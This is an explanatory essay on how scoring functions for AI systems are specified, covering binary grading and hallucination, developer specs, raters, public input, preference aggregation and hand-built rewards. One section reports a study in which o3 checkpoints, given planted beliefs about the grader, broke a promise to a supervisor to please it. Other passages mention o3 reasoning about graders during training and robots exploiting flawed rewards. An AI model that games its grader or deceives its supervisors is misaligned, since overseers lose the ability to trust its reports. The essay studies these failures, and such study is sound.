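# Specifying the scoring function of a general AI system: who sets the scores, and how wrong scores produce confident wrong answers

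## What a scoring function is and where it acts on an AI system

A scoring function is any rule that gives a number to the output or behaviour of an AI system. The number may come from a formula, a person, a test program or a second AI system, and developers use these scores both to train a system and to judge it afterwards. They depend heavily on scores because they do not write the system's behaviour line by line. Roy explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that designers choose the objective, the data and the algorithm, and an optimisation procedure finds the numerical settings inside the system (its weights). Roy adds that many researchers never have to choose the objective, since they work on established benchmarks with ready-made scores. In a real application, that choice can decide whether the project succeeds. It is even harder for a general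 system, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, because the same scores have to cover questions about both drug doses and film trivia.

The worry that a machine could score well while harming its owners goes back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had been looking at game-playing programs. The simplest gave numerical weights to things like pieces won and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. Checkers programs that also adjusted their weights from the record of past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener then imagined the same technique applied to nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country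 wanted, the machine might win on points even if the nation did not survive. His milder example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. He concluded that where a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

### Utility, loss, reward, reward model and metric

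Five different quantities get mixed up in discussions of this subject, partly because all of them are numbers attached to how well something went.

In decision theory, a **utility function** is a numerical description of what somebody prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem applies to a person who can compare any two gambles and whose comparisons never run in a circle. It also assumes that no outcome is so good or bad that a change in the odds could not offset it, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the person's choice between them. Under these conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but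 the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are not.

A **training loss** is a number that the optimisation procedure tries to reduce. For a language model learning to predict text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces the total loss on that batch.

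A **reward** is a score used in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number for it, and becomes more likely to do the things that earned high numbers. Nobody has to supply the correct output, as long as the attempt can be scored. The score can come from a **reward model**, which is trained on human or AI ratings to predict which output would be preferred, or from a test program that runs a piece of code and checks the result.

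A **benchmark metric** summarizes a finished model's performance on a fixed set of questions, for instance as the share it gets right, without changing the model's weights. Computing it requires an answer key (the reference answers or tests) and a grader (the person, program or model that applies the key).

### The path of one model through its scores

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The only scoring function at this stage is the prediction loss, which compares the model's predictions with the actual text. The model scores better when it gives high probability to whatever the collection contains, whether or not the text is true.

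In the later stages of training, called post-training, developers adjust the model with examples, ratings or rewards. When they use examples of good replies, they apply the same prediction loss as in pretraining to better text. When they use ratings or rewards, a reward model or an automated test scores the whole response, or a whole task such as repairing a program, rather than each next word. Developers can then score qualities that pretraining does not, such as helpfulness or correct output, but only those that the grader can detect.

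A training run produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and developers run their own evaluations to decide which of them, if any, to release. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, for example, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI mention OpenAI's internal datasets of hard engineering tasks. Evaluation scores don't change a checkpoint's weights, but they affect which model the public gets, because developers don't release checkpoints that score badly. The scores can also influence later training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour found in use into new evaluations and then improve their models against them, so measuring a model and optimising it are less separate than they seem.

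After a model's release, public leaderboards rank it against others by benchmark metrics. The ranking has no direct effect on that model, but its developers want the next one to do better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame for confident errors on this stage. Most of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards use binary grading, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Some benchmarks measure false statements directly, but Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index report's remark that these "have struggled to gain traction". Scoring can continue in daily use, where a monitor may check the model's actions as it works.

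### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In an earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates. The first could be read as March or July, and the others were in June and January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The paper's peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), traces such answers to both next-word prediction and evaluation by accuracy, each of which rewards unwarranted guessing.

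Instead of guessing, a system can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. A system can hallucinate less by lowering its coverage, and one that refuses every question never hallucinates, so neither the number of hallucinations nor the coverage is very informative alone.

A system is calibrated when its stated or implied probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 70% confidence to a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration does not require much knowledge, since a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated. It also does not guarantee that a system will abstain when it should. Under binary grading, a perfectly calibrated model that gives its best guess a 10% chance still gains by stating that guess as though it were certain instead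 of abstaining.

### The score and the true utility

Let *c* be the context, which includes the question and the circumstances of the person who asks it, and let *r* be the response. The true utility u(c, r) is how good the response is for the people concerned. The scoring function gives a number s(c, r) that is supposed to approximate u(c, r).

Suppose that one person asks for the load limit of a lift before moving a heavy safe, and another asks what an obscure acronym in an old newsletter stood for. In each case the model makes the same kind of mistake, a confident wrong answer. The second person is mildly misinformed. The first may be standing in the lift. With made-up but not unreasonable utilities, the two cases look like this:

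| Response | Score under binary grading, either question | True utility, acronym | True utility, lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −99 |

Now suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each question. Answering earns an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining earns 0, so the score favours answering both. In true utility, the acronym guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the model should make it. The lift guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 99 = −39, so the model should abstain.

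A score could match these utilities by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above the correctness threshold, t = L/(1+L), which is 0.2 for the acronym and 0.99 for the lift. A test question has an open rubric if it states how errors and abstentions will be scored.

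A score is mis-specified if it ranks some outputs differently from the true utility. Ranking the three certain results correctly is not enough to prevent this. A flat penalty of 0.25 for errors on every question would rank correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, as the true utilities do, but the model would still get a higher expected score by guessing about the lift than by abstaining. Whether a 60% guess ranks above an abstention depends on the sizes of the gaps between the scores, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's result implies.

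Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, attribute misspecification to the designer and define it as the gap between the specification the designer intended and the one implemented. They count the training environment and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification, along with the reward. The people who supply the scores can introduce subtler errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often blend what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For instance, a rater might give extra points to answers with citations because citations usually go with accuracy. The score then rewards citations whether or not the claims are accurate.

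Nobody can measure u directly. People have partial evidence from ratings, complaints, accident reports and their own judgement, so in practice they check one score against another and hope the second is closer to what matters.

### Whether a trained system pursues its score

Besides the gap between the score and what people value, there may be a gap between the score and the trained system's own objective, if it has one. Kenton and colleagues describe this possibility too, and say the second gap may show only in situations unlike those of training.

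The usual description of reinforcement learning does not allow for such a gap. Roy, for example, writes that an agent at its core seeks to maximise its cumulative reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks this misdescribes what reward does. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens the routines that were active just before, such as recognising and grasping rubbish. None of those routines has to refer to reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and he expects that training will not usually produce one.

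Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food and company. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, a system that heads for red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks their conditions do not hold for real agents, which never try every action. He concludes that reward is a schedule of reinforcement and should not be read as a measure of how good an outcome is, which is what a utility function provides.

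This seems logically right, because a training score selects behaviour and nothing in its definition makes it the system's goal. The essay is weaker on the empirical question of whether capable systems come to aim at the score anyway. Turner later limited its scope to one family of training methods, and he wrote in the original that he had not analysed language models that are pretrained on text and then put through reinforcement learning, which is now the standard case. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards before it receives its first reward, so it may already reason about the grader in ways that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

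*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that the rival predictions share a justification, since a system with any of the proposed motivations could behave in ways that score well. We therefore cannot determine which motivation a system has from its training scores alone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to take the pursuit of reward seriously as a possible motivation. It is a simple goal, and a system that has it needs no extra reasoning about why a good score would serve some other end.

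The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the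 grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence the model more as the run progressed, while comparisons between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Pairing opposite beliefs makes the result informative. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model taught only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. Teaching the model that another authority has the opposite preference makes that explanation much less likely.

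This is only limited evidence against Turner. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, whereas Turner claims that trained systems will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that explicit reasoning about graders and oversight increased during o3's reinforcement learning, but such reasoning appeared only rarely in samples of ordinary use. Still, a model whose honesty depends this much on what it has learned about the grader is noticeably different from the robot that simply picks up rubbish.

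A mis-specified score does harm on either account, because training strengthens the behaviour that the score wrongly rewards. If the system also aims at the score, good results on an honesty test become weak evidence that it is honest when nobody is grading. More training may not fix this, because a system that predicts the grader correctly gets the same reward as one that does the right thing for the right reason.

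## Deciding who sets the scores

A score passes on the judgement of the people who set it, whether or not the model comes to aim at that score. Developers write down how the model should behave, contractors and experts rate its replies, users click approval or disapproval, other AI systems do much of the marking, and benchmark maintainers decide what counts as correct. A few developers have also asked the public for suggestions. The developer has more power than the other groups because it hires the contractors, writes their instructions, picks the AI judge and decides which public suggestions to act on.

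### Developers and their written specifications

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, in May 2024. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root-level rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Rules that OpenAI can vary between products rank next, followed by the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and then those of the user. Guidelines come last, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, but the advice on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so a user can override it implicitly.

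That advice ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The document assigns no points to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the ranking. The first version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), acknowledged the general problem that its objectives supply only "a partial order on preferences", which settles some clear-cut choices and leaves the others open.

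So somebody else has to choose the numbers. Here are two invented sets of points that both respect OpenAI's ranking:

| Outcome | Lenient points | Strict points |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.1 | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −0.3 | −10 |

Under the lenient points, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by answering confidently, because a confident answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, a hedged answer 0.44 and no answer 0. Under the strict points, the same model should decline to answer, because a confident answer has an expected score of −3.4 and a hedged one −0.32. Two teams could therefore both follow the Model Spec faithfully and train models that behave in opposite ways.

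The document does indicate which way the points should move, since it calls for more explicit caution when the model is less certain and when a mistake could cost the user money or cause physical harm. Its worked examples label replies as compliant, as having minor issues or as violations, but these labels don't fit the ranking very neatly. On a hard mathematics problem, a wrong solution with an honest caveat has "minor issues", the same label as an admission of failure after several attempts. When the user asks for a cryptographic hash that the model has not memorized, a hedged wrong answer is a violation. Immediately declining the mathematics problem as too hard is also a violation, although the ranking places giving no answer above giving any wrong answer. The examples seem to reward effort and penalize false precision, neither of which is included in the five-place ranking.

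Developers also have their own interests. One of the Model Spec's three aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. In a separate ranking, for questions that probe confidential instructions, OpenAI treats revealing confidential information as worse than an outright lie. OpenAI says that such questions are very rare in normal use and usually come from people trying to trick the model, and it permits lying only to protect material explicitly marked as confidential. Still, a member of the public might well have ranked the lie as worse.

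One argument for letting developers set the scores is that they know the system and can act on their decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Publishing that version lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a decision. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models would still need such a document, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

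The Model Spec sets out what OpenAI says it wants, but readers can't work out from it how heavily wrong answers were penalised during training. OpenAI calls the document an interface and leaves out the details of how it trains for each behaviour. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the opposite of what the document specifies.

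Anthropic relies more on explanation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes a document that sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, the reasons for them, and advice on difficult trade-offs. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, *Claude's constitution*, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models, which the document is meant to shape, also contributed. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier text from memory, and that Askell then confirmed Anthropic had used it in training.

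In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists "calibrated" among the qualities that make up honesty in Claude's constitution. Developers can measure calibration, but it does not determine when Claude should decline to answer. Anthropic also notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit the constitution.

### Raters, experts and users

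Developers have traditionally turned their intentions into scores by paying people to compare replies. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

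The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of it, agreed about 77% of the time. These rates are fairly good for a task that depends so much on taste. However, most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so the data could not show where a second would have disagreed. The researchers also told contractors to put helpfulness first when rating replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore have reason to prefer a confident guess during training and mark it down in the final evaluation.

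In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Michael Zhang, Zhilin Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into ten categories and found that simple rating errors explained only a minority of cases. More often the request was unclear, or raters wanted different styles of reply. Standard reward models still tended to score one reply clearly higher in these cases, as if the raters had agreed.

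Hiring a more varied panel of raters helps only if they have different replies to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. If the candidate replies are all roughly alike, a rater who would prefer something different can't show it, and the ratings will overstate how much the raters agree.

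Ordinary raters also have trouble with specialized questions, so developers ask domain experts, such as physicians, to write marking criteria or judge replies. A physician can spot a plausible but dangerous dose that an ordinary rater would miss. But experts are expensive, and their expertise covers the facts better than the trade-offs. A cardiologist can say how likely a drug is to cause bleeding, but a patient may know better how much risk is worth taking.

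Users' clicks of approval are a tempting reward because users know what they wanted and the clicks cost the developer almost nothing. But the clicks are least reliable on the questions where hallucination matters. Someone who asks for a fact usually doesn't know it, so they may approve of a fluent but made-up answer and discover the error weeks later. Most users never click, and the clicks leave out people who are affected by a reply but took no part in the conversation.

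### AI judges and benchmark maintainers

An AI judge can apply a long document to far more replies than a human panel could read. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's original method, in which a model compared two replies against a written principle and its choices became training data for a reward model. The developer then influences the scores by wording the principle, which a reader can at least inspect, and by choosing the judge. The judge's verdicts depend on its own earlier training, which included other people's ratings, so using it does not bring in a new group of people. It may also have faults that no rater shares.

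Benchmark maintainers write the questions, the answer key and the rule for awarding points. Their advantage over the other parties is that everyone faces the same published test, so outsiders can compare companies that would each prefer a different one. But maintainers usually don't know who will rely on the answers. Under binary grading, for example, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the system is used for a pub quiz or in a hospital, and the rule affects developers who had no part in choosing it.

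### Asking the public

The public has a claim to be heard, since these systems affect many people who neither build nor rate them. Two experiments, each with about 1,000 participants, have tried to give the public a say.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by their voting patterns and identifies statements with support across the groups. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the popular statements as principles that an AI judge could use to choose between replies. Anthropic estimated that the resulting constitution overlapped by about half with the one its own staff had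 written.

The team then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. This is better evidence than a survey alone, because it shows that public input can change a trained model without an obvious loss of ability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for Claude 3. But the researchers had much discretion in turning votes into principles, and the sample covered only one country.

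OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of a series of prompts on subjects where good behaviour is a matter of opinion. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. The researchers had generated three of the replies to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants also explained their rankings, scored ready-made marking criteria and wrote their own.

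To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the document and rank the same replies. People agreed with this AI ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and expressing uncertainty, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated procedure missed, for instance that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

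The 80% figure is hard to interpret. It measures agreement with how one model, the ranker, interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from those preferences rather than from the Spec. A different ranker could also give different results. The participants judged replies one prompt at a time, without weighing principles against each other, and never saw the final proposals.

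The public also had only an advisory role. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. The company said it would be less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority. There are defensible reasons for this, such as the risk of mass political manipulation, which a person ranking a single reply has no reason to consider. Neither experiment asked people how many right answers they would give up to avoid one confident wrong one, so specialists still decided the penalty for errors.

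### Combining rankings that conflict

Even with a representative panel, somebody has to choose a rule for combining its opinions. Suppose a model could give three replies, A, B and C. 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority then prefers A to each of the other replies. But if each reply is scored by adding the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, B comes first with 140%, ahead of A with 120% and C with 40%.

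| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the other replies by a majority, so it wins under majority rule. B has the highest sum, so it wins under the Borda count. Both results are defensible, since most people prefer A to B, but 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

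A standard reward model follows the Borda count, though its developers may never have chosen that rule. It gives each reply one number and uses the difference between two numbers to predict how often raters will prefer one reply to the other. If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting numbers make each reply's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. A reply with a higher sum in the table therefore gets a higher reward. With C fixed at 0, the fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B.

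Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's politics or expertise, or whether the developer had asked for helpful or harmless replies. They propose predicting a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. The developer can tell from a wide range that the average may hide a conflict, but not how to resolve it.

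Under the Borda count, whoever chooses the candidate replies can also affect which one wins. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding C, which every rater likes less than B, makes B the winner. Even with the same list of replies, the choice of pairs can change the winner. If raters compared A with B much more often than they compared either with C, the fitted rewards would favour A. The people who select replies and pairs for rating are therefore setting scores too, probably without seeing this as a political decision.

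No combining rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that the collective choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should therefore pick a rule deliberately, using what voting theorists know about the faults of each. This seems hard to dispute, because a developer who fits a reward model has already picked a rule, whether or not they have examined it.

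Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Average utility is then 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the majority values B at 0.1, and the minority is nearly indifferent, valuing B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9. The rankings have not changed, but average utility is now 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. A rule that uses only the rankings must choose the same reply in both cases, so it will get one of them badly wrong.

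Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the size of this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method delivers. In their model, raters choose somewhat randomly but are more likely to choose the reply with higher utility when the difference is large, so how often they choose a reply partly indicates how strongly they prefer it. The parameter β measures how sharply their choices respond to these differences. The best guarantee any method can give is a distortion of about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of replies that no alternative beats in a majority vote on average, achieves this guarantee.

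Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β even in a simplified setting. In practice, developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs the raters compared. These are worst cases, and they don't show that today's chatbots serve people badly on average. A method with a better guarantee also doesn't always give a better result. In the worked example, Nash learning would choose A, which is the worse choice under the first set of utilities.

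### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think a better voting rule would still leave the system with the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the basic material of human values. People often work out what they prefer from reasons and values, but a record of the choice leaves out the reasons. Two raters may both choose a blunt medical reply, one because it is honest and the other because it is short, and the record doesn't show that they would disagree about the next case.

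They also question whether every pair of options has a ranking. Someone asked to compare a kind reply with a frank one may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. This violates the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If a rating form requires a choice, people will make one, but the resulting number may reflect that requirement more than their preferences. Preferences also change, and a system that people talk to every day can help change them.

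Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors and accountants somewhat like this. A good accountant keeps honest books even for a client who would prefer otherwise. OpenAI's Model Spec goes some way in this direction. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own, and it gives the models duties towards the people they work for.

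One objection is that standards don't remove the need for scores, because training still requires somebody to say which of two replies meets the standard better. OpenAI's ranking of right, wrong and withheld answers shows how much a standard can leave undecided. A second objection is that negotiation brings back the problem of aggregation, because people will disagree about standards as well as replies. The Collective Constitutional AI project settled its principles by counting votes. A defender of preferences can also allow for incomparable options, for example by letting raters answer "neither", although the training procedure will eventually need a way to break the tie.

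These replies show that preferences are hard to do without as evidence, but not that a good answer is whatever people prefer. On an ordinary factual question, a rater who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a confident reply to a hesitant one, even though the same rater would probably agree beforehand that an assistant should not make things up. Scoring by the rater's choice rewards the confident reply whether or not it is true. To score by the agreed standard, the developer has to find out whether the reply is true.

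## Setting the scores by hand

The most direct way to turn a standard into a score is to write a formula. The designer lists the attributes that matter, finds a way to measure each one, gives each a weight and adds up the results. For a self-driving car, the list might include distance covered, collisions, fuel and passenger comfort. The designer then trains a system to maximize the total, watches how it behaves, and changes the weights or the list until the behaviour looks right.

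Most of the evidence on setting scores by hand comes from simulated cars and robots, where the scoring function is often short enough for a reader to work out which behaviour it rewards. Developers of language models also write scores by hand, usually as marking rubrics, and run into many of the same problems.

### Choosing weights by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail. For eight of these, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, and in every case they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem by giving the reward, the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step and the discount factor (how much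 less a reward counts when it comes later).

Engineers tune almost everything, but Knox and colleagues object to tuning the reward because it defines the problem. They argue that a designer who keeps changing it to suit one solution may end up with a reward that works only in the setting where they tested it. Knox and colleagues make an exception for a designer who watches the system and realises that their idea of good performance was wrong.

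They also propose a check that requires no training, which compares the scores for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

A stricter check is to calculate how often a car can crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Suppose a reward gives +1 per kilometre and −100 per collision. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes once every 100 km gains 100 points and loses 100, so it also scores 0. A car that crashes once every 150 km scores higher than the parked car, even though it is too dangerous to be on the road.

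The same calculation works for a single trip. On a 10 km trip, arriving safely scores 10 points and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking are equally good when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, which gives p of about 0.905. Parking corresponds to abstaining, so this value of p is the correctness threshold t. The threshold formula gives the same result, because a crash loses 9.5 times as many points as a safe trip earns, so L = 9.5 and t = 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905.

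Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the others suggest that designers are bad at choosing crash penalties by intuition. If a reward gives +1 per kilometre, the crash penalty must be a million points to require a million kilometres between crashes.

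Knox and colleagues accept that such a large penalty can teach an inexperienced car never to move. They suggest starting with a competent driving policy, or with a small temporary penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves, so that the final score can still reflect how bad a crash is.

### Rewards that suit one learning method

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. True performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

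The researchers tested 5,196 such rewards with different settings of one learning algorithm. A reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One reward led to an average total of about 94,300 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 with 0.99. A reward can therefore look good because it happens to suit the learning algorithm's settings, and the designer may not notice until somebody changes them.

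Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for this world. Of these, 53% submitted a reward whose best strategy differed from the intended one in at least some layouts. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and chosen one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not chosen another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

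The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation looked on its own. One participant gave +1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. Because rewards add up over time, the best strategy under these reasonable-looking scores was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step without risking the walk to the food.

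This is only one toy world, so it can't show how often professional designers make such mistakes. But the participants knew the true goal exactly and had only four numbers to choose, and a designer of scores for a general assistant has neither advantage.

### Getting a language model to write the reward

Researchers now give much of this work to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual loop. A language model writes several rewards as short programs, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most promising reward after seeing the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, a robot trained on the best of eight rewards succeeded 89% of the time, while one trained on the worst never succeeded.

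The study compared six published methods with equal training budgets and tested 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback for the model. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots. Of 67 simulated humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and both raters judged all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg. The judgment of two raters who helped write the paper is weak evidence on its own, but the researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well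 as the trained humanoids. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, and a better search for high scores would not have fixed the problem.

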